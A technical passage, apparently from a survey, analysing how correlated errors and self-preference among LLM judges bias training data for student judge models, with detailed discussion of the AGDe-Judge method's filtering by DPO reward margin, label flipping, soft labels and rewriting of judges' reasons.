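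How much a change of model family helps varies between studies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce labelling project with 21 judge configurations, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a smaller difference between within-family and cross-family correlations, about 0.11 on RewardBench and 0.05 on the sentence test. Asking the same model again helps least. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several verdicts from each judge on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries that mixed families also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

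Part of this correlation comes from hard items that most models get wrong. Kohli tried to control for difficulty using disagreement among the human raters, and most of the shortfall in accuracy remained. But items that people find clear can still be hard for models, so this may understate the role of difficulty. When both models choose the wrong label, it stays in the consensus set whatever the cause. The cause still matters for the remedy, because choosing another auxiliary model can't do much about a pair that nearly every model gets wrong.

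A model of a different design may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the 84 items where one of these models, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the verdicts from three ordinary judge models repeated its error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

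Some of these may not be errors, because human raters disagreed on most of Jev's confident ones. The criteria given to the judges, which Rao and Callison-Burch wrote, may also have left out conventions the raters followed. An auxiliary model given the same criteria as the teacher could go wrong in the same way. Training data could be another link between the models' errors, because the Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its synthetic training examples, and one of the three ordinary judges was from the same model family.

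### Models that resemble each other

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect shared mistakes to favouritism. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models would pick the same option if each drew from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. With two options and firm choices, c_exp is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. On the losing pairs of the worked example that is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. With a correlation of 0.5 the models actually agree on 0.76, which gives κ = 0.49.

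Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. The partial correlations between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, which Liu and colleagues used as an auxiliary model, had a correlation of 0.60. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Shared errors explain at least part of this preference, since a judge that would give the same wrong answer will accept it from another model.

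Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The strongest available model is therefore not always the best auxiliary, because its errors may be less independent of the teacher's. In the worked example, an independent auxiliary model that errs on 30% of pairs leaves a label error of 22% on the losing pairs. One that errs on only 20%, but whose errors on the losing pairs have a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's, leaves 24%.

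An auxiliary model could also favour the teacher's answers because it finds their style familiar. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. They first looked at how much more each judge supported its own family than the others, and this mostly tracked answer quality (a correlation of 0.95). Qwen's answers were the best, so its judge looked very biased, while Yi's weak answers hid its judge's bias. To remove quality from the comparison, they held the answers fixed and changed the judge:

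lift = support from the same-family judge − average support from the other judges

For Qwen's answers, the lift is 0.620 − 0.544, or 7.6 percentage points. The lifts for the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The same subtraction could test an auxiliary model by comparing its support for the teacher's answers with other judges' support. This test would not detect a preference that all the judges share.

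Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens of other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their regression, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. Wataoka and colleagues had found that most of the open models they tested favoured text that was predictable to them more strongly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A small model from another company may predict GPT-4's style well because it was trained on GPT-4's text. Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage also found that judges favoured smaller student models more strongly, and an auxiliary model is usually small.

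### An audit of shared failures

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, set out to separate shared blind spots from shared difficulty. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology. Their co-failure index for models i and j is

BEI(i, j) = (1/T) Σₜ (1 − dₜ)ʷ (Yᵢₜ Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ pⱼₜ)

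where T is the number of questions, Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i fails question t and 0 otherwise, and dₜ is the share of the other models that fail it. The term pᵢₜ is how often model i would be expected to fail a question of that difficulty. The weight w makes failures on easy questions count for more. With w = 1, suppose that 10% of the other models fail a question and that each of the two models had a 10% chance of failing it. If both fail, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the sum. A joint failure on a question where all those figures are 80% adds only 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07.

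The shared-wrong-answer measure covers only the questions that both models fail:

CIG(i, j) = (1/T) Σₜ (−log cₜ)(Zₜ − cₜ)

Here Zₜ is 1 if the two models chose the same wrong option and 0 otherwise. The chance of a match, cₜ, depends on how popular each wrong option was among the other models that failed. If nine wrong options are equally popular, cₜ is 1/9 and a match adds 1.95. If nearly every model that fails picks the same option, cₜ is close to 1 and a match adds almost nothing.

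Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had the highest value on both measures. The next highest pair on the shared-wrong-answer measure was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (0.0525), followed by GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini (0.0523). By this measure, GPT-4o was about as similar to another company's model as to GPT-4o-mini.

To test whether dependence predicts bias, the researchers had three judges (GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) mark the models' answers to 1,000 separate questions in law and business. They measured over-endorsement through precision, the share of answers marked correct that are correct. A judge over-endorses a model if its precision for that model is lower than its overall precision. Over-endorsement had a rank correlation of 0.508 with the co-failure index and 0.520 with the shared-wrong-answer measure. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the same estimates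 of dependence had correlations of 0.441 and 0.457 with over-endorsement. The ordinary correlation between two models' failures was a much weaker predictor, at 0.063 and 0.187.

These results call for caution, partly because the co-failure result depends on the weight. The correlations were 0.289 and 0.032 with w = 0. The main results use w = 1, which was the best of the six values tried, on both benchmarks. Precision also depends on how often the model being judged is right. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% for a model that is right 80% of the time, and 75% for one that is right 40% of the time. That judge would seem to over-endorse the weaker model even though it treats both alike, and the reported correlations don't adjust for this.

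Two further limits affect the choice of an auxiliary model. First, both measures use the other models as the baseline, so an error that nearly every model makes counts as question difficulty and barely affects the result. If most models overrate long, detailed answers, the audit would not flag a teacher and an auxiliary model for sharing that habit. Second, the shared-wrong-answer measure can't use pairwise verdicts. These allow only one wrong verdict, so cₜ is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the total is 0. A trainer would have to estimate the measure from ordinary multiple-choice questions and hope that the result carries over to judging. The MATH-500 result gives some support for that hope, and Kuai and colleagues also used the measures to weight judges in a panel, which a later section covers.

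### The two auxiliary models in AGDe-Judge

Liu and colleagues ran their method separately with two auxiliary models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. They describe such models as inexpensive, decent judges that aren't biased toward the teacher's answers. But they don't report how often either model errs on losing pairs, or how strongly its errors correlate with GPT-4's, so both conditions are assumptions.

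The evidence is mixed on whether it matters that GPT-3.5-Turbo comes from the teacher's own maker. Li and colleagues found little leakage between it and GPT-4o, and Wataoka and colleagues found that it had almost no preference for its own answers. In one of their examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer opened by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5's went straight to the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. However, Wataoka and colleagues didn't measure how GPT-3.5 judges GPT-4's answers against a third model's, which is what an auxiliary model has to do.

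The students' scores on OffsetBias, where GPT-4 wrote all the worse answers, give some indirect evidence. Training on GPT-3.5's data lowered Mistral's score, as the previous section described, while training on Qwen2.5's raised it from 0.322 to 0.360. However, the full AGDe-Judge method did slightly better with GPT-3.5 (0.391) than with Qwen2.5 (0.373), and both scores are higher than any student reached by copying one model. The auxiliary model's own preferences evidently don't fully determine the result, and its other job, rewriting the teacher's reasons, may matter more.

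The experiment was also an easy test of whether the two models' errors are independent. GPT-4's verdicts in Auto-J had already passed a human check, so the teacher's error rate a is close to zero by that standard, and the consensus set mostly drops pairs that the auxiliary model got wrong. Correlated errors would do much more harm on a dataset with unchecked verdicts.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the auxiliary model had introduced a preference for its own answers by looking at the student's verdicts on MT-Bench pairs in which one answer came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They concluded that it had not. They didn't repeat the check for Qwen2.5, and GPT-3.5 was the easier test because its self-preference is weak. An average over all pairs can also hide a narrower bias. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on records of models using software tools, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by only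 0.012 on average, within the range for the other four models it judged. But on one metric, the accuracy of the sequence of tool calls, it overrated itself by 0.172 and none of the others by more than 0.008.

Checking for that preference is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the auxiliary model favours GPT-4's answers. Liu and colleagues could have tested this with data they already had, the MT-Bench pairs that include a GPT-4 answer and have a human preference. Having GPT-4 and each candidate auxiliary model judge the pairs where humans preferred the other answer would give estimates of a, b and φ. With 100 such pairs, the standard error of φ would be about 0.1, small enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from zero.

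## Filtering, relabelling and re-weighting the verdicts

When the auxiliary model and the teacher disagree about a pair, the simplest option is to drop it. The first stage of AGDe-Judge instead trains a third model on the pairs where the two agree, then uses that model's scores to decide which records stay in the training data.

### From agreed pairs to a reward margin

The auxiliary model writes reasons as well as a verdict, so the trainer has two records for each pair. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 Auto-J pairs at random from the consensus set and used DPO to train Meta's open model Llama-2-7B on them. The preferred answer in each pair was the one both judges had chosen.

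The trained model, Mᵢ, writes no reasons and gives no verdict. It reads an existing answer and returns the probability that it would have produced that text itself. For a record whose verdict prefers answer r⁺ to answer r⁻, the reward margin is

t = log (Mᵢ(r⁺ | q) / M_ref(r⁺ | q)) − log (Mᵢ(r⁻ | q) / M_ref(r⁻ | q))

and the training loss on a consensus pair is

loss = − log σ(β t)

This is the ordinary DPO loss, written in terms of the margin. The June 2025 preprint describes M_ref as the reference "assistant" model, which doesn't fit the experiments, because both formulas require access to the model's weights and OpenAI has never released those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. M_ref must therefore be Llama-2-7B before its DPO training, so the auxiliary model affects the margin only by determining which of the teacher's verdicts enter the consensus set.

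Suppose DPO training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 7, from −210 to −203, and that of the other answer by 1, from −180 to −179. The margin is 7 − 1 = 6. Liu and colleagues drop records whose margin falls below a threshold, so they would keep this one at a threshold of 5 and drop it at 10. A margin of 6 means that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's has grown about 400-fold. But under DPO's formula, the probability that the preferred answer is better is σ(β × margin), which is only 65% when β is 0.1, a common setting. Thresholds of 5 and 10 correspond to 62% and 73%.

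The researchers filter both the teacher's and the auxiliary model's records, which also relabels some pairs and crudely re-weights others. If the two judges disagree about a pair and the margin for the teacher's verdict is 6, the margin for the opposite verdict is −6. At a threshold of 5, the filter keeps the teacher's record and drops the auxiliary model's. If the signs are reversed, it keeps the auxiliary model's record instead, which in effect changes the pair's label. When the judges agree, the filter keeps both records or drops both, so the agreed pairs that survive count twice in the student's training.

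Training a third model has advantages over keeping only the consensus set. It can recover disputed pairs, discard agreed pairs where the answers hardly differ, and average out the two judges' random mistakes. It can't average out a mistake that both judges make regularly. If both tend to overrate long answers, the DPO model will learn from its 1,000 examples that long answers are better, and the wrong verdicts may receive some of the largest margins.

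### What can produce a large margin

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly writes DPO's reward as a sum over tokens:

log (Mᵢ(r | q) / M_ref(r | q)) = Σₖ log (Mᵢ(token k | q, earlier tokens) / M_ref(token k | q, earlier tokens))

A long answer has more terms in the sum. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.03, an answer of 40 tokens gains 1.2 and one of 400 tokens gains 12. A verdict for the long answer has a margin of 10.8 and passes even the strictest threshold, although the change per token was the same for both answers. If training lowers every log-probability by 0.03 instead, the short answer gets the advantage. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens removes this effect, but the margin formula in AGDe-Judge does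 not do this. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that its selection method still worked without length normalisation. This is limited reassurance for a judge's training data, because a bias towards long answers is one of the faults that the filter should remove.

A large margin also doesn't mean that training has made the preferred answer likely. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run in which the log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. Those changes imply a margin of 3,000, even though the model had begun to produce some garbled text.

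Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared rewards computed from a model's own probabilities with rewards from an explicit reward model, which adds a small layer that outputs a score. The two can share the same data, loss and starting model, but the probability-based rewards relied more on superficial cues in the tokens and often generalised worse. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also examines this weakness in DPO's rewards. Since GPT-4's habits show up largely in its wording and level of detail, a scorer that relies on surface cues is a questionable choice for this job. A trainer could replace it with an explicit reward model using little extra compute.

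The DPO model also scores the pairs it was trained on, which make up about 29% of Auto-J (1,000 of 3,400). Training directly increased the margins on these pairs, so they are more likely to pass the threshold whether or not their verdicts are right. Deng and colleagues used 2,000 of 61,135 pairs (about 3%) for the same purpose in one dataset, so the overlap mattered much less there. Training two scorers on separate halves of the data, and using each to score the other half, would avoid this overlap.

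### Why the method keeps large margins

Filtering by margin comes from *Less is More*, which shares two authors, Xun Deng and Fuli Feng, with the AGDe-Judge paper. Deng and colleagues were choosing data to train chatbots, not judges. They assume that each pair has a true reward difference m and that whoever labels it sees m + ζ, where ζ is an error. The probability of a correct label is then σ(m + ζ). If ζ = −2, a pair with m = 4 is labelled correctly 88% of the time, compared with 98% without the error. For a pair with m = 1, the probability drops from 73% to 27%. Wrong labels should therefore be rarer among pairs with large margins.

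They also show that noise shrinks a reward model's learned weights towards zero. If the labels are coin flips, the best weights are zero. Selecting pairs with a large m + ζ has the opposite effect, partly because it favours pairs in which the error supported the label.

That last step is harmless, even useful, when errors are random in direction, but a teacher's preference for its own answers always biases the verdict the same way. When the teacher's answer wins, a large m + ζ may reflect a good answer or a strong preference, and selection by margin will favour both. The argument applies to AGDe-Judge only to the extent that training on the consensus set has already removed the preference from the scorer.

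Deng and colleagues tested several selection rules by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 selected pairs and having GPT-4 judge the results. The datasets were Reddit summaries (TL;DR), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH) and UltraFeedback, a large collection of scored model answers. These are the win rates in percent.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
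|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest DPO margins | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| DPO margins near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Most negative DPO margins | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| DPO and external margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Negative margins identified harmful data on all three. Large positive margins were less dependable, and on TL;DR they did much worse than random selection. The best overall rule combined the DPO margin with one from an external reward model. It converts each margin into a probability pᵢ that the label is right and then computes

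p = Π pᵢ / (Π pᵢ + Π (1 − pᵢ))

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the result is 0.8. If either source gives a probability of zero, which happens for any margin of −2 or lower, the pair drops to the bottom of the ranking unless the other source gives a probability of one. Like the agreement check, this formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. The two margins were only weakly correlated. DPO margins from 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models were strongly correlated, so adding a second DPO model of another size would contribute little. AGDe-Judge adopted the DPO margin but not the external one.

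Papers disagree about whether to keep the pairs with large margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends keeping the 10–15% of pairs with the smallest DPO margins, because they produce larger updates. The size of an update is proportional to σ(−βt), where t is the margin. With β = 0.1, this is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.27 at a margin of 10. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found that DPO margins and external margins often give contradictory assessments of the same data. They prefer pairs whose external margin is large and whose DPO margin is still below it.

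Much of the disagreement probably depends on how reliable the labels are. A model can learn the most from close pairs if the labels are right, but if many are wrong, the errors are concentrated in those pairs. Both considerations apply to a judge's training set, because the judge most needs practice on the same close pairs that are most likely to be mislabelled.

### The threshold test

Liu and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 5 and 10 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the auxiliary model. The table below also includes their run without the filter. All four student models were trained on rewritten reasons, which the next section describes. Preference-Bench is the test split of the Preference Collection, and humans have checked the JudgeLM test items.

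| Test | No filter | Threshold 0 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (GPT-4's answer is worse) | 0.335 | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.239 |
| MT-Bench | 0.679 | 0.708 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.598 | 0.586 |
| JudgeLM | 0.774 | 0.753 | 0.792 | 0.736 |
| Preference-Bench | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.832 | 0.850 |

Liu and colleagues explain that a low threshold leaves too many biased verdicts in the data and a high one leaves too few records to train on. A shortage of records is plausible, because Auto-J has only about 3,400 pairs to begin with, but Preference-Bench accuracy was highest at a threshold of 10, where the data were scarcest. Another possible cause, suggested by an older study of reward models described below, is that pairs with very large margins are too easy.

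The first half is harder to reconcile with the run without the filter. A threshold of 0 removes the fewest records, and it removes only those with negative margins. Records like these were the harmful ones in Deng and colleagues' experiments, so a threshold of 0 should do at least as well as no filter, but it scored 6 points lower on OffsetBias. The score then rose by 11 points at a threshold of 5 and fell by 15 at 10, so only the threshold of 5 beat no filter.

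With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points, so the choice of test items is unlikely to explain such swings. Differences between training runs might explain them, and Liu and colleagues report only one run per setting. They also compare the thresholds on the same tests that they use to report the method's success, which favours whichever setting scored well by chance. Several runs at each threshold would show how much of the pattern is due to chance. Training on a random subset as large as the one kept at a threshold of 10 would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which data remain.

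The filter on its own, with the original reasons, gave an OffsetBias score of 0.274. This is a clear gain over the 0.182 of GPT-4's student, but about the same as a student trained on GPT-3.5 alone (0.269). Filtering GPT-4's records alone gave only 0.207. A small gain is expected here, because Auto-J's human check had left few errors in GPT-4's verdicts for a filter to find.

### Dropping and flipping

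The simpler alternatives to AGDe-Judge's first stage need only the two verdicts. The previous section's worked example, with independent errors, shows how they compare. Sorting its 1,000 pairs by the two verdicts gives these averages.

| Teacher's choice | Auxiliary model's choice | Pairs | Teacher's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer | Teacher's answer | 392.5 | 15% |
| Teacher's answer | Other answer | 282.5 | 50% |
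| Other answer | Teacher's answer | 107.5 | 16% |
| Other answer | Other answer | 217.5 | 3% |

When the teacher votes against its own answer, it is usually right, even if the auxiliary model disagrees. Dropping every disagreement throws away 107.5 such pairs. Dropping only the disputed pairs in which the teacher chose its own answer keeps 717.5 pairs instead of 610 and reduces the teacher's excess win rate to 4.9 points instead of 8.6. This rule requires the trainer to know who wrote each answer.

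Flipping a verdict replaces y with 1 − y. If a share p of the verdicts was wrong before flipping, a share 1 − p is wrong afterwards, so flipping helps only when p is above one half. In the example, p is just under one half for the disputed pairs in which the teacher chose its own answer. Flipping all of them would correct 140 verdicts and spoil 142.5. It would also turn a 17.5-point excess for the teacher into a shortfall of about 11 points, and a trainer who watched only the teacher's win rate might mistake the drop for success.

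Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used a stronger signal. They trained ten reward models on the same human preferences, in different random orders, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models tended to score the dispreferred response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label. Reward models trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages did worse than guessing on the validation set, and flipping those labels made the data useful.

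GPT-4's labels supported the vote. In validation groups of 500 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs with the lowest average margin, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. Flipping labels should therefore help on the pairs with the lowest margins and make no difference on those near zero, many of which have no clear winner. In one example, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both answers only asked what kind the user had in mind.

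Neither the vote nor this check would do much to remove a teacher's preference. All ten models learned from the same labels, so the vote would not correct a bias that runs through those labels. Using GPT-4 to check the labels would also be circular if GPT-4 were the teacher whose preferences were in doubt.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the top 10% of pairs. Its training loss quickly fell to zero while its validation loss rose, which they attribute to simple surface patterns in those pairs. This may help explain the poor results at a threshold of 10.

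Flipping a verdict in a judge's training set creates a problem that doesn't arise for reward models, because the written reasons still argue for the answer the new verdict rejects. AGDe-Judge avoids this contradiction by keeping each final verdict with the reasons written by the judge that gave it.

### Soft labels

A trainer who is unsure about a verdict doesn't have to choose between keeping it and reversing it. A soft label states how likely the verdict is to be right. If the chance of error is 22%, the target becomes 0.78 instead of 1, and the loss for a preference-trained model is

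loss = − 0.78 log σ(βt) − 0.22 log (1 − σ(βt))

This loss is smallest when σ(βt) = 0.78, which means βt = ln(0.78 / 0.22), or about 1.27. With β = 0.1, training pushes the margin t towards 12.7 and no further. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps widening it. A judge that writes its verdict can be trained in an equivalent way, with a target probability of 0.78 on the token that names the favoured answer and 0.22 on the alternative.

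In the earlier example, 22% of the labels were wrong among the agreed pairs that the teacher's answer should lose. A trainer can't use this rate directly, because identifying those pairs would require the true verdicts. A trainer can use the error rates in the table above, which depend only on what the two judges chose. They give targets of 0.85, 0.50, 0.84 and 0.97 for the teacher's verdict. The disputed pairs in which the teacher chose its own answer then carry almost no information, as they should. Under these targets, the teacher's answers are expected to win 500 times, which is the true number.

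That result depends on good estimates of the error rates. If the models' errors on the losing pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the teacher's answer is better in only 74% of the pairs where both models prefer it, so the target of 0.85 is too high. Detecting this takes human labels on a sample of pairs, since the two models' verdicts alone would not reveal it.

Label smoothing, the common shortcut, applies the same target, such as 0.9, to every pair. It discourages overconfidence but does little against a one-sided preference, because the target for a wrong verdict still favours the wrong response. Wang and colleagues found that soft labels helped on the pairs with the largest margins, where the labels kept the loss from going to zero.

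Robust DPO starts from a known error rate ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

robust loss = [ (1 − ε) L(r⁺, r⁻) − ε L(r⁻, r⁺) ] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the DPO loss with the preferred answer listed first. Averaged over random flips at rate ε, the two L terms combine so that the wrong direction cancels, leaving the loss that correct labels would have given. At ε = 0.22 the multipliers are 1.39 and −0.39. As ε approaches one half the denominator approaches zero, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information.

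The cancellation works only if every pair has the same chance of a flip. In the example the average rate is 22.5%, but the rate is 40% on losing pairs and 5% on winning ones. A correction based on the average is therefore too small where the teacher is biased and too large where it isn't. GPT-4 disagreed with voters on 57.5% of the pairs its answer lost, which is past the point where the formula stops working.

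### Weights on the loss

Weights leave the verdicts alone and change how much each record counts:

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dropping a record is the same as setting its weight w to 0. An agreement-based scheme might use 1 for agreed pairs and 0.3 for disputed ones. A weight can also come from the estimated probability p that the verdict is right, for instance w = 2p − 1, which gives 0.56 for p = 0.78 and zero for p = 0.5. At the start of DPO training, where the margin is zero, a weight of 0.56 has the same effect as a soft label of 0.78, because both make the update 0.56 times as large as it would be for a full-weight pair with a target of 1. Later in training, the soft label stops raising the model's probability for the preferred answer once it reaches 78%, while the weighted pair keeps raising it towards 100%, with smaller updates than a full-weight pair would give.

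A positive weight can reduce a wrong verdict's influence but can't reverse it. Agreement-based weights also leave errors that both models share at full strength. A later section covers weights from a deliberately biased model.

When a student judge also learns to write reasons, a soft label changes only the target for the verdict, so the student still learns the teacher's reasons at full weight. A lower weight reduces the influence of the whole record, including reasons that may have been good.

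### Estimating the error for each pair

Several methods from 2026 try to estimate during training how likely each label is to be wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) computes this flip probability for every pair. In a test where 20% of the labels had been deliberately flipped, the estimate averaged 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time. The estimates are useful for adjusting soft labels but too weak for reversing verdicts outright, since even the flipped pairs averaged less than one half.

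A method that corrects labels using the model in training can confirm that model's own mistakes. *PLC-DPO* limits this by making only 1.9% of its total correction in the first fifth of training. Extending the initial period of ordinary training from 7% to 30% raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects labels for individual reasoning steps over several rounds. It first uses a language model to remove one known source of error, which leaves few wrong labels. That step is needed before strong disagreement between the trained model and a label is more likely to mean a bad label than a bad model. A teacher that is wrong on 40% of some group of pairs leaves too many wrong labels in that group for this to hold.

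Even the overall error rate is hard to estimate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 6.09% of UltraFeedback's pairs as noisy. In the *PLC-DPO* experiments, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs that the researchers had treated as clean. Read as error rates, these figures would give soft targets of 0.94 and 0.77 for labels from the same dataset. Some of the disagreements must be the reward model's own errors, but counting them would require a trusted set of verdicts.

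Deliberately flipping preference labels is a standard test in this area. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares its method with label smoothing, robust DPO and others at flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. Such tests measure how well a method resists a given amount of noise. To imitate a teacher's preference, an experimenter would have to flip labels only on pairs that the teacher's answer should lose. A model can learn that pattern as easily as it learns real quality, so a method that copes well with 40% random flips could still fail on fewer biased ones.

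## Rewriting the written reasons and the answers

Even if every verdict were corrected, the training data would still contain the teacher's reasons, which make up most of the text a student judge learns to reproduce. The verdict in the fact-check record described earlier had passed a human check, but a student trained on its reasons would learn to count one added remark as several advantages. In AGDe-Judge's second stage, the auxiliary model writes new reasons to replace the teacher's.

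### Flaws first, then new reasons

The auxiliary model, Mₐ, starts by reading the question and both answers and listing what is wrong with each:

cₐ = Mₐ(q, r₀, r₁, w)

Here w is the prompt, in which Liu and colleagues ask for bullet points and suggest flaws to look for, such as irrelevance, factual errors, verbosity and failure to address the core of the question. They tell the model not to rank the answers, and to say so when an answer has no major flaws. The input doesn't yet include the teacher's reasons, so they can't influence which flaws the model finds.

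The model then writes the new reasons:

vₐ = Mₐ(q, r₀, r₁, v, cₐ, e, o)

where v is the teacher's text, e is any auxiliary material and o is a second prompt. This prompt presents the teacher's text and the list of flaws as two reference evaluations, and asks for a new evaluation that makes sense without them. In the essay case, a good list would note that the second answer offers debate themes instead of essay topics and is much longer than the request requires. The new reasons could still credit its pros and cons, but would have to weigh them against those faults.

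The student then trains on the new text. Liu and colleagues use a loss that divides the student's probability by the reference model's. Since the reference model is frozen, the training updates are the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Rewriting reduced the measured bias more than filtering did. On OffsetBias, GPT-4's student scored 0.182. Rewriting alone raised the score to 0.335, filtering alone to 0.274, and both together to 0.391. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4's reasons can pass on its preference even when the verdicts are the same. However, humans had already checked Auto-J's verdicts, so the filter had little to correct.

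### Three prompts compared

Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the auxiliary model. For plain combination, they showed it the teacher's evaluation and its own earlier one, and asked it to write a new one. For rephrasing, they showed it only the teacher's evaluation. The last column below gives the scores of the student trained on GPT-3.5's own verdicts and reasons.

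| Test | Plain combination | Rephrasing | Flaws first | GPT-3.5's data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (GPT-4's answer is worse) | 0.271 | 0.320 | 0.391 | 0.269 |
| Preference-Bench | 0.868 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.874 |
| MT-Bench | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.715 | 0.695 |
| RewardBench | 0.932 | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.931 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.570 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.565 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.690 | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.681 |
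| JudgeLM | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.792 | 0.735 |

On six of the seven tests, the student trained with plain combination scored within one percentage point of the student trained on GPT-3.5's data alone. GPT-3.5 may mostly have repeated its own earlier evaluation when it saw it next to the teacher's. That would also explain why plain combination did best of the three on Preference-Bench, where GPT-3.5's student scored 0.874 and GPT-4's scored 0.721. Preference-Bench never compares GPT-4 with another model, so a high score there is little evidence about favouritism.

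The rephrasing prompt is an instruction to write a new evaluation, using the teacher's as a guide to structure, reasoning and tone, not just to paraphrase it. The student trained on these evaluations scored 0.320 on OffsetBias, about the same as Mistral before any training as a judge (0.322). The flaws-first student scored 7 percentage points higher, but still chose GPT-4's bad answer about six times in ten.

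Some of that lead may come from overlap between the flaw prompt and the test. GPT-4 wrote the bad answers in OffsetBias under instructions to go off topic, include errors or leave the answer incomplete, and the flaw prompt lists irrelevance, factual inaccuracy and failure to address the question. A student trained on the resulting reasons could get better at spotting such faults while still favouring GPT-4's style. However, the flaws-first student also beat plain combination by 2 to 3 points on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, so it may have learned something that applies beyond planted faults.

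None of the three versions kept the list of flaws while leaving out the teacher's reasons, so it is unclear whether the teacher's text still helps at this stage.

### Invented flaws and mismatched verdicts

A model asked to list the weaknesses of each answer may invent some, even if it is allowed to report none. A good answer could then end up with as many listed flaws as a bad one, and a long answer gives the model more to criticise. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the listed flaws were real. The same model also writes the final reasons, so there is no independent check for invented flaws. A person could check for them by comparing a sample of the lists with the answers.

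The auxiliary model writes all of the new reasons, so its own preferences can also enter the data. The earlier check looked for a preference for GPT-3.5's own answers, so it would not detect a more general tendency, such as penalising long answers when the user needs the detail. The prompt names verbosity as a flaw, which could encourage this tendency in any auxiliary model.

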